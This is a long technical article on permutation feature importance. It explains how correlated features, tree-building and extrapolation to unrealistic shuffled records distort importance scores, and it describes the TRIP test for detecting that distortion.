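Fisher and colleagues give a mathematical argument for using the same data twice. Training tends to select a model that happens to fit its records well, so a guarantee about one model chosen in advance doesn't apply to the selected model. They therefore prove that, with high probability, the estimated ratio is within a certain margin of the true ratio for every model in a class, including whichever one training selects. The margin shrinks as the number of records grows and widens as the class becomes more complex. They measure complexity by the number of representative models needed for every model in the class to have nearly the same expected loss as one of them.

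The bound is helpful for a model such as a linear one with three features and 100,000 records, but the training and validation scores will be almost the same there anyway. It offers little reassurance about a flexible model with 50 features and 200 records. The bound also requires the training error to stay above a known positive value, and a model that memorises its records can have a training error close to zero. Fisher and colleagues say that the intervals from their bounds are too wide for practical use, and they use the theory only to show when the estimates are sensible.

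Held-out records are the better default, because most people want to know which features help on new data. The early edition of Molnar's book left the question open, but a later edition advises using unseen data. The later edition also suggests methods that don't depend on the error, such as SHAP, for finding out which features a model uses, whether or not they help. Training scores are still useful for comparison. The scikit-learn manual notes that a feature that is important on the training records but not on held-out ones may be causing the model to overfit.

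The table lists the main explanations for each result, with a check for each.

| Result on validation records | Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | The model uses the feature on its own | Plot the average prediction against the feature |
| Rise | The model uses it together with another feature | Shuffle both; with independent features, a joint score well below the sum of the two suggests an interaction |
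| No change | The model ignores the feature | See whether any individual prediction changes |
| No change | Another feature carries the same information | Try to predict the feature from the others |
| No change | The metric is too coarse | Score probabilities or whole distributions |
| No change | The model is poor | Compare its error with that of a constant prediction, and try another type of model |
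| Fall | Chance | Use more shuffles and, if possible, new validation records |
| Fall | The model overfitted the feature | Hold back some training records and retrain; the score on them is zero or negative |
| Fall | The relation has changed | Do the same; the score on the held-back training records is positive |

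## What does correlation do to the scores?

Sources that compute permutation importance the same way disagree about how correlation affects the scores. *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* (2026), which applies machine learning to topology, warns that the method can underestimate the importance of correlated features. *TRIP* (2025), which proposes a test for misleading scores, finds that the method considerably overestimates their importance.

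Both can be right because they compare the score with different standards. The score also depends on how the model happened to divide its weight between the correlated features. Shuffling also creates unfamiliar records, on which a model can fail badly. The calculations here exclude this problem by assuming that the model's rule holds for every combination of values.

### A linear model with the right coefficients

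Suppose the outcome is y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise, where the noise is unrelated to the features, and a linear model has learned both coefficients exactly. Before shuffling, each prediction is off only by the noise, so the mean squared error is the variance of the noise.

Now shuffle x₁ and call the replacement value x₁′. The term β₂x₂ is the same in the outcome and the prediction, so it cancels. The prediction misses by

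β₁(x₁ − x₁′) + noise.

The average square of this is β₁² times the average of (x₁ − x₁′)², plus the variance of the noise. The values x₁ and x₁′ come from unrelated records, and the average squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance. Subtracting the baseline error leaves

importance of x₁ = 2 × β₁² × Var(x₁).

The other feature has dropped out, and its correlation with x₁ has dropped out too. The same happens with any number of features.

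*Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) proves this formula for normally distributed data. It also proves a version for additive models, in which each feature adds its own contribution, which may be nonlinear. A feature's score is then twice the variance of its contribution.

*Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (Bladen, Cutler and Wisler, 2025) derives the linear formula again, for the square root of the score. The paper's simulated linear models matched the formula almost perfectly. Their scores rose with correlation, but only because the method used to correlate the features also increased their variances.

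If y = x₁ + x₂ + noise and both features have a variance of 1, each feature scores 2 × 1² × 1 = 2. The score is exactly the same whether the correlation between the features is 0 or 0.9.

### Too high or too low compared with what?

Other measures of the importance of x₁ change a great deal in the same example.

| Measure for x₁, by squared error | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance, model with both features | 2 | 2 |
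| Permutation importance, model with x₁ alone | 2 | 7.22 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 2 | 0.38 |
| Removal importance | 1 | 0.19 |

When a model is trained on x₁ alone, x₁ also predicts part of x₂'s effect, so its best coefficient rises from 1 to 1.9 and its score rises to 2 × 1.9², or 7.22. When a model is retrained without x₁, its error rises by only 0.19, because x₂ predicts the rest of x₁'s variance (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). Conditional permutation importance, which replaces x₁ only with values that are realistic given x₂, is twice that, or 0.38, for the model with both features.

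So a score of 2 understates how well x₁ predicts the outcome by itself, and greatly overstates what x₁ adds to x₂. It is right at both correlations as a measure of the coefficients.

*TRIP* describes the scores as inflated because it compares them with conditional ones. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) counts it as a fault that a redundant feature's importance need not vanish as its correlation with another feature approaches 1. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) makes the opposite complaint, that conditional scores and the total Sobol index can substantially underestimate the importance of highly correlated features. The papers disagree about what importance should mean, not about the arithmetic, since x₁ does have a coefficient of 1 and a model can do almost as well without it.

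The choice of standard mattered in *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* (Wies, Miltenberger and colleagues, 2023), a study of about 60,000 American kidney transplants. Its random forest predicted how long patients would survive without losing the new kidney. Donor kidney quality had the second-highest permutation importance of the 29 features. But the allocation rules offer better kidneys to patients with a better prognosis, so kidney quality also carries information about the recipient.

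Wies and colleagues predicted kidney quality from the other features, then trained a new forest with kidney quality replaced by the part those features couldn't predict. The importance of kidney quality fell substantially, while that of the recipient's age and diabetes rose. Some of kidney quality's original score therefore reflected information it shared with the recipient's characteristics, but it remained in second place.

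### Models that share the weight

With strongly correlated features, the data may not determine the coefficients. In the extreme case, the outcome is 2x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. Each of these models is then perfect:

| Model | Importance of x₁ | Importance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 8 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 2 |
| 3x₁ − x₂ | 18 | 2 |

All three models make identical predictions for every real record. The second model splits the weight equally, and because the formula squares the coefficient, halving it quarters the score. The two scores add up to 4, half of the original 8. If ten copies shared the weight equally, each would score 0.08, for a total of 0.8. Redundancy can also raise scores, as in the third model, because nothing in the data limits how large two opposing coefficients can get.

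The training method determines which of these models we get. Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients, splits the weight equally between exact copies. The lasso, which penalises their absolute values, tends to keep one feature from a correlated group at random and discard most of the others, as Gregorutti and colleagues note. More generally, Fisher and colleagues point out that a feature can be important to one accurate model and unimportant to another.

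Random forests tend to split importance between correlated features. In an example from Altmann, a forest predicts the risk of a heart attack, and a person's weight yesterday is its most important feature. If the analyst adds the person's weight today, some trees use yesterday's weight and others use today's, so each column gets only part of the importance. Body weight is as useful for the prediction as before, but both columns may now rank below another feature.

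scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* shows how far this can go with a breast cancer dataset. A random forest classified about 97 percent of the test records correctly. Yet shuffling any one feature lowered its accuracy on the training records by at most 0.012, and the changes on the test records looked like chance. The forest could get much the same information from the remaining features. Accuracy is also a coarse metric, which probably contributed.

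An analyst who trusted these scores might conclude that no feature matters. The eli5 documentation warns that if we drop every feature that scores below some threshold, we may drop a whole correlated group at once, however useful the group is.

### Larger groups

Gregorutti and colleagues calculated how quickly the scores fall as a correlated group grows. In their set-up, there are p features with variance 1, every pair has the correlation c, and each feature has the same correlation τ with the outcome, whose variance is also 1. The best linear model gives each feature a coefficient of τ / (1 − c + pc), so

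importance = 2 × (τ / (1 − c + pc))².

With τ = 0.7 and c = 0.5, a feature on its own scores 0.98. In a group of two correlated features it scores 0.44, in a group of five 0.11, and in a group of ten 0.03. Scores from random forests trained on simulated data, with groups of 2 to 62 features, followed this curve.

This result differs from the constant score of 2 in the earlier example because the two calculations hold different things fixed. The earlier example keeps the coefficients at 1, so, ignoring the noise, each feature's correlation with the outcome rises from 0.71 to 0.97 as the features become more correlated. Gregorutti and colleagues fix the correlation with the outcome instead, so the coefficients have to shrink. Their calculation suits a dataset to which someone keeps adding measurements of the same thing, while constant coefficients suit features that have separate effects but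 happen to be correlated.

This drop in scores can change how the features rank. In another of their examples, two features each have a covariance of 0.7 with the outcome and a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Four independent features each have a covariance of 0.6 with the outcome. The formula gives the correlated features a score of 0.27 each and the independent ones 0.72 each, so the two most informative features rank last. If we remove one of the correlated features and retrain, the other's score rises to 0.98 and it ranks first. Gregorutti and colleagues therefore recommend recomputing the scores after every removal when using them to select features.

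Negative correlation raises the score. For two features with τ = 0.3, the score is 0.18 if they are independent, 0.06 if their correlation is 0.8 and 4.5 if it is −0.8. In the last case, the features largely cancel out and the small remainder predicts the outcome, so the model needs large coefficients.

The same happens with positively correlated features whose coefficients have opposite signs. Suppose a model predicts fluid retention from a patient's sudden weight gain, which it calculates by subtracting yesterday's weight from today's. Shuffling either column replaces a change of perhaps one kilogram with the difference between two people's weights, which could be thirty kilograms.

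### Why random forests often favour correlated features

Altmann simulated 1,000 records in which four features had equal effects on the outcome and the first two were correlated with each other. A linear model gave all four about the same importance at every correlation. In a random forest, the correlated pair scored higher than the independent features once the correlation exceeded 0.5, with an average rank of about 1.5, compared with about 3.5 for the independent features. The pattern was weaker in a support vector machine. Altmann attributes the forest's result to poor predictions on records unlike its training data, but the method for choosing each tree's questions can also favour correlated features.

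Training builds a tree one split at a time. To choose the first split, it compares how well each candidate feature separates the outcomes by itself, without considering what later splits could add. If y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and the first two features have a correlation of 0.9, x₁ by itself appears to have an effect of 1.9, because it also stands in for x₂. The independent feature x₃ appears to have only its own effect of 1. Trees therefore tend to split on x₁ or x₂ first. Every record passes through the first split, so shuffling its feature sends many records down the wrong branch.

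An idealised forest for y = x₁ + x₂ shows how this raises the score. Suppose half of the trees use only x₁, the other half use only x₂, and each tree has learned the slope of 1.9. Then x₁ scores 7.22 in half of the trees and 0 in the rest, an average of 3.61 instead of 2. If we instead average the trees' predictions and score the whole forest on test records, each feature has a coefficient of 0.95. The formula for exact coefficients doesn't apply because the true value is 1, but the general covariance formula for linear models gives x₁ a score of 2 × 0.95 × (1.9 − 0.95 × 0.9), or about 1.99. In this example, the inflation comes entirely from scoring the trees separately.

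Coefficients with opposite signs can reverse the effect. If the outcome is 2x₁ − 2x₂ and the features have a strong positive correlation, each feature predicts almost nothing by itself. Bladen and colleagues note that tree-based models understate the importance of correlated features in such cases. With an accurate linear model, each feature would score 8 if both variances are 1.

In *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (2010), Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues tested random forests on a linear outcome with 12 features. The first four had correlations of 0.9 with one another, and the rest were independent.

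| Features | Correlated group | Coefficient | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | yes | 5 | 0.82 |
| x₃ | yes | 2 | 0.80 |
| x₄ | yes | 0 | 0.78 |
| x₅, x₆ | no | −5 | −0.36 |
| x₇ | no | −2 | −0.15 |
| x₈ to x₁₂ | no | 0 | 0 |

An accurate linear model would give x₁, x₂, x₅ and x₆ a score of 50 each, x₃ and x₇ a score of 8 each, and the others zero. x₄ has no effect of its own, but used alone it predicts the outcome much better than x₅ does. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) had already traced the advantage of correlated features partly to tree building and partly to unrestricted shuffling.

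Nicodemus and colleagues generated 500 datasets of 2,000 records and grew forests of 5,000 trees. When each question in a tree had one randomly chosen candidate feature, the correlated features scored higher than the uncorrelated ones regardless of their coefficients. With three candidates, and more so with eight, the scores moved closer to the coefficients, and x₃ and x₄ fell relative to the features with large effects.

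Competition between candidates can explain this. When x₄ is one of three candidates, there is a 65 percent chance that neither x₁ nor x₂ is among the other two. When it is one of eight, that chance falls to 11 percent, so x₄ usually competes with a correlated feature that predicts better. Even so, correlated features often scored higher than uncorrelated ones with equally large coefficients. The paper's conclusion warns that a large number of candidates can inflate the scores of correlated features, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that the scores moved closer to the coefficients.

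How often a forest uses a feature doesn't reliably predict these scores. With more than one candidate feature per question, the forests used x₅ and x₆ slightly more often overall than the correlated features x₁ and x₂, because correlated features compete with one another for places in a tree. The forests used x₁ and x₂ more often only at the first question.

When Nicodemus and colleagues kept the same correlations but set every coefficient to zero, the inflation almost disappeared. The correlated features scored only about 0.014 higher than the rest, and they describe the ordinary score as unbiased in this case. For correlation to make irrelevant features look important, then, at least one feature in the correlated group has to be related to the outcome. The scores divided by their standard errors, which the randomForest package produces by default, were clearly biased whether or not any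 feature mattered.

Nicodemus and colleagues also question whether "bias" is the right word for the higher scores. The scores don't match the coefficients, but a random forest doesn't estimate coefficients. In a genetic study, markers that lie close together on a chromosome are often correlated. A high score for a marker like x₄, which has no effect but is close to one that does, can help researchers find the right region. In a small study that is looking for the features that have an effect themselves, the same score is misleading.

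### What the score of a forest approaches with more data

Bénard and colleagues proved what a random forest's importance scores converge to as the number of records grows. They assume that the forest eventually learns the true relation and that every combination of feature values can occur. With squared error, the score of x₁ approaches the average squared difference between the true relation's prediction for a record and its prediction for the same record with x₁ shuffled.

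Among records with the same values of the other features, the real predictions vary because x₁ varies. The shuffled predictions also vary, independently of the real ones. The average squared difference between the two is therefore the variance of the real predictions, plus the variance of the shuffled predictions, plus the squared gap between their averages. These three terms are shown here for y = x₁ + x₂ + noise.

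| Term | What it measures | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total Sobol part | Variation in the real predictions when the other features are fixed | 1 | 0.19 |
| Marginal Sobol part | The same variation in the shuffled predictions | 1 | 1 |
| Third term | Squared gap between the average real and average shuffled prediction | 0 | 0.81 |
| Sum | Permutation importance | 2 | 2 |

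The total Sobol part is the total Sobol index multiplied by the outcome's variance. It is the variance that we can no longer explain without x₁, so it shrinks when another feature can provide the same information. The marginal Sobol part doesn't account for this overlap because shuffled values of x₁ are unrelated to x₂. It can therefore stay high even when we could remove x₁ from the model with little loss of accuracy.

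The third term arises because shuffling changes the average value of x₁ among records with the same x₂. If x₂ is 1, the real values of x₁ average 0.9, so the real predictions average 1.9. The shuffled values average 0, so the shuffled predictions average 1. In general, the gap is 0.9 times x₂, and its square averages 0.81. Bénard and colleagues find no clear interpretation for this term. The term is zero when the features are independent and grows as they become more dependent.

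So the share of the score that reflects information only x₁ provides changes with the correlation, even though the score stays at 2. At a correlation of 0.9, that share is less than a tenth.

In additive models, the first and third terms add up to the second, the marginal Sobol part, so the whole score is twice that part. The marginal Sobol part is here the variance of the feature's own contribution, so the result matches the formula of Gregorutti and colleagues. This simplification fails when features interact. Bénard and colleagues give an example with five normally distributed features of variance 1. The outcome is 1.5 × x₁ × x₂ if x₃ is positive and x₄ × x₅ if x₃ is negative, plus noise in both cases. The correlation is 0.9 between x₁ and x₂ and 0.6 between x₄ and x₅.

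| Feature | Total Sobol index | Limit of the permutation score, divided by twice the outcome's variance |
|---|---|---|
| x₃ | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| x₄, x₅ | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| x₁, x₂ | 0.07 | 0.64 |

Removing x₁ or x₂ would hurt the model least, but these features have the highest permutation importance. The third term accounts for about two thirds of their score.

The test-data and tree-by-tree versions for random forests both approach the sum of all three terms. The version that scores the whole forest on out-of-bag records approaches the sum without the marginal Sobol term, because averaging predictions over many trees, each with its own shuffle, removes the variation in the shuffled predictions. In the two-feature example, this version gives a score of 1 instead of 2. If the features are independent or the true relation is additive, its scores are all half as large as in the other versions, so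 the ranking stays the same. If the features are dependent and the relation includes interactions, the versions can rank features differently.

### Choosing a few features or ranking them all

Bénard and colleagues distinguish two reasons for measuring importance. One is to find a small set of features that predicts well. If two influential features are strongly correlated, we should then discard one. The total Sobol index suits this purpose because it is low for a feature that others can replace. The marginal part and the third term are unhelpful here because they can keep both features near the top of the ranking.

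The other reason is to find and rank all influential features so that experts can study them. Here we should keep both features, because they may be different physical quantities with different explanations. If we relied on the total Sobol index, we would overlook them because their values would be low. Permutation importance works quite well for this purpose if the true relation is additive, because its limit then depends only on each feature's own contribution and is zero for features that have none. When features are independent, the total Sobol index suits both purposes, and permutation importance gives the same ranking. When features are dependent and also interact, the third term makes permutation importance misleading for both purposes.

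Scores that would rank features correctly with unlimited data may not do so with a realistic amount. Bénard and colleagues simulated 1,000 records with 200 features in five groups of 40, similar to data on gene activity. Features in the same group had correlations of 0.8, and different groups were independent. Only one feature per group affected the outcome, with a coefficient of 2 in the first group and 1 in the others. Because the relation was additive, these five features would have had the highest scores with unlimited data.

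Tree-by-tree scoring never ranked those five features as the top five. In one set of results, the feature with a coefficient of 2 came first, but the next seven were all features from its own group that had no effect on the outcome. Scoring the whole forest on out-of-bag records did better, but identified all five in only a third of the runs.

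## What happens when shuffling creates records that could not exist?

A medical dataset might record each patient's sex and whether they are pregnant in separate columns. If an analyst shuffles the pregnancy column, some men will be recorded as pregnant. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, use this example to warn against permutation importance when features depend on each other. If half the patients are men, the shuffled data will contain about as many pregnant men as pregnant women.

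Shuffling can create such records in many tables. Data on daily bicycle rentals might have columns for the weekday, public holidays and working days, and shuffling the working-day column produces Wednesdays that are neither holidays nor working days. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

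Training chooses a model by its errors on the training records. No training record describes a pregnant man, so the model's prediction for one can be anything without affecting the training error. Suppose again that x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ and the outcome is 2x₁. For a real record in which both features equal 1, the models 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ − x₂ all correctly predict 2. If shuffling changes x₂ to −1, they predict 2, 0 and 4. The training records can't determine which of these predictions is right, because x₁ and x₂ are equal in all of them. The validation records also lack such combinations, so a low validation error doesn't show that a model's predictions for shuffled records are accurate.

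Combinations that are possible but very rare in the real data cause similar problems, and shuffling makes them common when features are strongly correlated. If two normally distributed features have equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, about a third of shuffled records have a larger gap between the two values than 99.7 percent of real records do. With a correlation of 0.5, only about 3 percent of shuffled records do.

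### A test with known coefficients

Hooker and Mentch simulated data for which they knew the correct ranking of the features. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, and each feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Eight were independent. They generated the other two, x₁ and x₂, from a Gaussian copula by drawing two normally distributed values with a correlation of 0.9 and converting each to its percentile.

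| Feature | Coefficient | Importance in the true model | Correct rank (10 is highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ (correlated) | 1 | 0.17 | 6 |
| x₃, x₄, x₅ | 1 | 0.17 | 6 |
| x₆ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x₇ | 0.5 | 0.04 | 2 |
| x₈ | 0.8 | 0.11 | 3 |
| x₉ | 1.2 | 0.24 | 9 |
| x₁₀ | 1.5 | 0.38 | 10 |

The five features with a coefficient of 1 share ranks 4 to 8, which average 6. The scores follow from the formula for linear models, so the correlation does not change them.

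In each of 50 simulations, Hooker and Mentch generated 2,000 records and trained a linear model, a random forest and a neural network with 20 hidden units. They then averaged the feature ranks across simulations. When all ten features were independent, all three models ranked them correctly. When the correlation was 0.9, only the linear models still did. The forests and the networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, which has a larger one.

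This problem is separate from the disagreement about what importance should mean, because Hooker and Mentch compare each score with the one that the same shuffling would give if the model had learned the true relation. The forests failed this comparison both when the whole forest was scored on the training records and when each tree was scored on its out-of-bag records, so scoring trees separately can't be the only cause.

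In a second version, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8, so that both should rank below x₃, x₄ and x₅. They varied the correlation from 0 to 0.9 and the number of records from 100 to 5,000. With few records, even a weak correlation lifted x₁ and x₂ above the three stronger features. With more records, this error disappeared for weak correlations but only shrank for strong ones. In those cases, the average rank of x₁ and x₂ should have been 4 but never fell below 5.

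The preprint became a journal article, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, in *Statistics and Computing*. The revised version keeps the ten-feature model and distinguishes two effects. First, shuffling ignores the dependence between features even when we know the true relation exactly, and whether that is a fault depends on the purpose. Second, a trained model can predict badly on shuffled records, which makes its score a biased estimate of the score that the true relation would get.

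Hooker and colleagues also describe how this bias can affect feature selection. Some analysts repeatedly drop the lowest-scoring feature and retrain. If the scores of a correlated pair are too high, the procedure keeps both features and discards stronger ones. The analyst may end up with a set of near-duplicates that add little to one another.

### How an irrelevant feature gains importance

To find the cause, Hooker and Mentch reduced the problem to two features. The outcome was x₁ plus a little noise. The other feature, x₂, had no effect on the outcome but again had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. They trained 100 random forests, each on 200 newly generated records.

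If we plot x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical axis, the real records form a band from the bottom left to the top right, leaving the other two corners empty. Shuffling x₂ moves records up or down, so the shuffled records fill the whole square, including those corners.

A tree also makes predictions in those corners. Each of its leaves, the end points of its branches, covers a rectangle of the plot, and the tree predicts the average outcome of the training records inside it. A leaf that covers the empty bottom-right corner must therefore extend either left, to records in which both features are low, or up, to records in which both are high. The correct prediction in this corner is high because x₁ is high, so leaves that extend left give predictions that are far too low.

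Suppose a tree first splits on whether x₂ is below 0.5. A real record with both features at 0.9 goes to the upper branch, where the tree can predict about 0.9. After shuffling, its x₂ might be 0.1, which sends it to the lower branch, where almost all the training records have an x₁ below 0.7. However the tree divides those records further, it can only average their outcomes, so its prediction will probably be below 0.7 although x₁ is still 0.9. This raises the error, which makes x₂ appear to matter.

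A tree may well split on x₂, because x₂ predicts the outcome nearly as well as x₁. If each split is limited to one randomly chosen feature, about half of the splits have to use x₂. This does little harm on the real records. In the corners, some trees predict according to x₁ and others according to x₂, so the forest's average falls in between.

Hooker and Mentch describe this using potential nearest neighbours, the training records that could share a leaf with a given record. For a record in an empty corner, almost any training record is a potential neighbour, including many with very different values of both features. If the features were independent, training records would be spread across the whole square, and the potential neighbours would be close by.

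This explains why x₂ gains importance when it has no effect, but not why both correlated features gained in the ten-feature test. Hooker and Mentch give an additional reason. Trees tend to flatten a feature's effect near the ends of its range, because the most extreme records share a leaf with less extreme ones. The correlated pair has a stronger joint signal, so the trees split on one or the other more often and flatten their effects less. Because this part of the inflation comes from how trees are built, the ten-feature test doesn't show how much extrapolation adds by itself.

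### Neural networks and other flexible models

Neural networks are unstable in the empty corners. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data from the two-feature example, and the predictions varied much more from one network to the next in the corners than along the diagonal. Under squared error, this variation raises the score whatever its direction. A prediction that is 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low adds 0.09 to the squared error.

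Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature test, again with 2,000 records and a correlation of 0.9, and got a different result for neural networks. The random forests inflated the scores of x₁ and x₂, as before, but the scores for the networks and the linear models stayed close to those for independent features. The networks' average squared error on new records was about 0.01, which is the variance of the noise, so they had learned the true relation almost perfectly. The forests' error was 0.12. A well-trained network can evidently extrapolate correctly when the true relation is as simple as a weighted sum, so Hooker and Mentch's result doesn't hold for every network.

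According to Hooker and Mentch, importance scores become misleading when a flexible model is combined with dependent features, and neither condition is enough alone. If the features are independent, shuffled records look like real ones, so even a very flexible model is predicting on data similar to what it was trained on. A plain linear model has only one coefficient per feature. If the true relation is linear and there are enough records to estimate the coefficients well, the model also predicts accurately for combinations of feature values that are missing from the data.

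A linear model loses this protection once it includes interactions. Borgonovo and colleagues show this with the Boston Housing data, which have 506 records and 13 features. They trained a neural network, a random forest and a linear regression with a term for every pair of features. The regression was the most accurate on test records, with an R² of 0.92.

Yet shuffling ZN, which describes how much land is zoned for large plots, raised the regression's squared error by about 220. The variance of the house values is only about 84, so the model did far worse on the shuffled records than if it had predicted the average value for every house. When Borgonovo and colleagues used more realistic replacement values, the error rose by only 0.72, and RAD and TAX replaced ZN as the most important features.

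Some drop is normal for correlated features even when the model is exact, but it was only about fivefold in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, compared with about three-hundredfold here. Pairwise terms can have this effect because they multiply features. If two features are never high in the same real record, their product is always small in the training data, so the data barely constrain its coefficient. Shuffling can then make the product very large.

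The random forest's scores changed much less. A forest can't predict a value outside the range of its training outcomes, which limits its errors, but the regression has no such limit. Borgonovo and colleagues also computed the regression's SHAP values, which require predictions for mixed records too. One of those predictions was about −1,000 for a house with a value of 8.8.

### When the scores are still useful

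A model's predictions for impossible records are relevant when the question is how that particular model behaves. Molnar and colleagues say extrapolation can be the right choice for studying a model's sensitivity outside its training data. They describe scores from ordinary shuffling as true to the model but not to the data.

A model's behaviour on these strange records matters if similar records can occur in use. Suppose a factory model uses temperature readings from two neighbouring sensors, which normally agree. If one sensor fails and sends readings unrelated to the real temperature, the model receives records much like the shuffled ones. A high score for that sensor is a useful warning, even if the other sensor could have supplied the same information. A similar warning about records of pregnant men is useful only if data-entry errors are common.

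Hooker and colleagues accept the distinction, contrasting their own aim of learning about the true relation with a "model audit" that only summarises a fixed model. But even in an audit, a single average can hide where the errors come from. If shuffling raises the error by 1 on the 90 percent of records that remain realistic and by 100 on the other 10 percent, the score is 10.9, of which 10 comes from the unrealistic records.

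Another reply is that the problem should fade as models improve. The best possible predictor ignores null features, which add nothing once the other features are known, so a positive average score for one must come from imperfect training. In *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) tested how quickly this imperfection disappears. Their outcome was x₁² plus noise, and x₂ was a null feature whose correlation with x₁ ranged from 0 to 0.9. They trained a wide range of scikit-learn models with default settings on 800 records, tested them on another 200, and repeated the experiment 100 times.

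For most models, the score of x₂ was close to zero, but support vector regression and k-nearest neighbours still relied slightly on x₂ at very high correlations. K-nearest neighbours did so because it averages the outcomes of the most similar training records. For a record in an empty corner, these neighbours lie on the diagonal, and which ones are nearest depends on x₂ as well as x₁. When the correlation was fixed at 0.6, all the methods relied less on x₂ as the number of records grew.

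These results are more reassuring than Hooker and Mentch's, but they concern a null feature in a problem with only two features, so they don't show that a forest would rank ten features correctly. Reyero Lobo and colleagues themselves recommend realistic replacement values for real data, where the number of records is always limited.

More data also fill the corners very slowly, and never include combinations that are impossible. In the copula with a correlation of 0.9, fewer than one real record in 100 million has x₁ in its top tenth and x₂ in its bottom tenth, compared with one in 100 after shuffling.

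### Checking for extrapolation

Before interpreting any scores, Molnar and colleagues recommend checking for dependence between features, using correlation and at least one measure that can detect nonlinear dependence. In their example, two strongly dependent features have a correlation close to zero. A test based on correlation did not detect the dependence, but one based on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion did.

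Dependence between inputs shows that shuffling will create unusual records. To see how the model responds to them, Borgonovo and colleagues compare its predictions before and after shuffling. In the Boston regression, shuffling ZN produced many predictions far outside the usual range. This check works with any model and requires no extra training, but it can't catch wrong predictions that look plausible, such as those a forest makes in the empty corners of the input space.

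*TRIP* introduced the **TRIP test** for random forests in 2025. It measures how far a shuffled record is from the training records that determine its prediction, which are the ones in the leaf where the shuffled record ends up in each tree. If those training records are far away, the forest is extrapolating.

Some distance is normal even for a realistic record, so the test needs a standard of comparison. Before training, the analyst adds a baseline feature made of random numbers between 0 and 1. This feature is independent of all the others, so shuffling it creates no unrealistic records. The procedure is then:

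1. Train the forest with the baseline feature included.
2. Shuffle the feature of interest. For each record, compute the average distance to the training records in its leaves, over all trees.
3. Put the feature back, shuffle the baseline feature instead, and compute the same distances.
4. For each record, subtract the baseline distance from the feature's distance. The average of these differences is the test statistic.
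5. For each record, randomly decide whether to swap the two distances, then recompute the average difference. Repeat this many times.
6. The p-value is the share of these random averages that are more extreme than the actual one.

The null hypothesis is that the average difference is zero, meaning that shuffling the feature causes no more extrapolation than shuffling the baseline. If that is true, it shouldn't matter which distance carries which label, which justifies swapping them. Each swap reverses the sign of that pair's difference. If ten records all have a positive difference, only one of the 1,024 possible combinations of signs is all positive, so an average as high as the actual one would be very unlikely by chance.

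*TRIP* tried this on simulated data with 500 records, where the outcome was the sum of eight features plus noise. Two features had a correlation of 0.75, and the others were independent. The p-values for the correlated pair were between 0.0001 and 0.0002. For each independent feature, the median p-value was well above 0.5.

In another simulation, the first two features were the sine and cosine of a random angle. Their correlation is zero, but they are strongly dependent because every real record lies on a circle of radius 1. Either feature can be 0.9, but not both at once. Shuffling still produces such impossible records, and the test was able to flag both features because it measures distances instead of correlation.

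The results were less clear for weak dependence. One simulation had three features with correlations of 0.75 and another three with correlations of 0.25. The test flagged the first group but usually did not flag the second, where the middle half of the p-values ran from about 0.3 to 0.7. The second group's scores were only slightly higher than its conditional scores. *TRIP* advises against treating 0.05 as a strict threshold, since a small distortion can still change the ranking of features with similar scores.

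On real data, the test was most useful for the features an analyst would care about most. *TRIP* used 13 measured properties of 178 Italian wines to predict which of three grape varieties each came from. Proline, flavonoids, colour intensity and alcohol had the largest gaps between ordinary and conditional scores, and much lower p-values than properties with small gaps, such as ash and malic acid.

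*TRIP* treats conditional permutation importance as the true score, which makes some of its evidence look stronger than it is. In one simulation, six of the eight features formed two groups of three, with correlations of 0.75 within each group. Ordinary shuffling ranked the two independent features last, while conditional shuffling ranked them first. But with an exact linear model, all eight features would score 2 under ordinary shuffling, and the six correlated ones would score 0.71 under conditional shuffling. Much of the gap between the two methods would therefore exist even if the model made no bad predictions. The stronger sign of distortion is that ordinary shuffling ranked the independent features last when all eight should have tied.

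Similarly, a low p-value shows that the shuffled records are unusually far from the relevant training records, but the predictions for them could still be right. With enough records, the test can also detect extrapolation too slight to affect the ranking.

The test stops working when there are many features, because distances between records become more alike. *TRIP* tried 10 to 250 features with 50 to 150 records. As features were added, the p-values of dependent features rose and the test no longer detected them. Other ways of measuring distance didn't solve the problem, and adding records helped only slightly.

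The suggested remedy is to combine the features into a few components before training, using sparse principal component analysis, which is designed to build each component from a limited set of features. In a simulation with 150 features in six correlated groups, this produced six components. The test found no sign of extrapolation, and the ordinary and conditional scores largely agreed.

The remedy only partly worked on gene data from patients with and without prostate cancer. *TRIP* reduced the 630 most variable genes to seven components, but three of these still had noticeably lower p-values and larger gaps between the two kinds of score. With only 34 test records, the evidence was weak either way. The scores also describe whole components, so a researcher can't use them to identify which gene in a component matters.

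## Can the shuffling be restricted to realistic values?

Ordinary shuffling can give a home the room count of any other home. Conditional permutation importance allows only room counts that occur among homes with the same other features, so a 35-square-metre flat may get one room or two, but not nine. With x for the feature, z for the other features, f for the model and L for the loss, the two scores are:

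- ordinary importance = E[L(y, f(x′, z))] − E[L(y, f(x, z))], where x′ comes from the marginal distribution of x;
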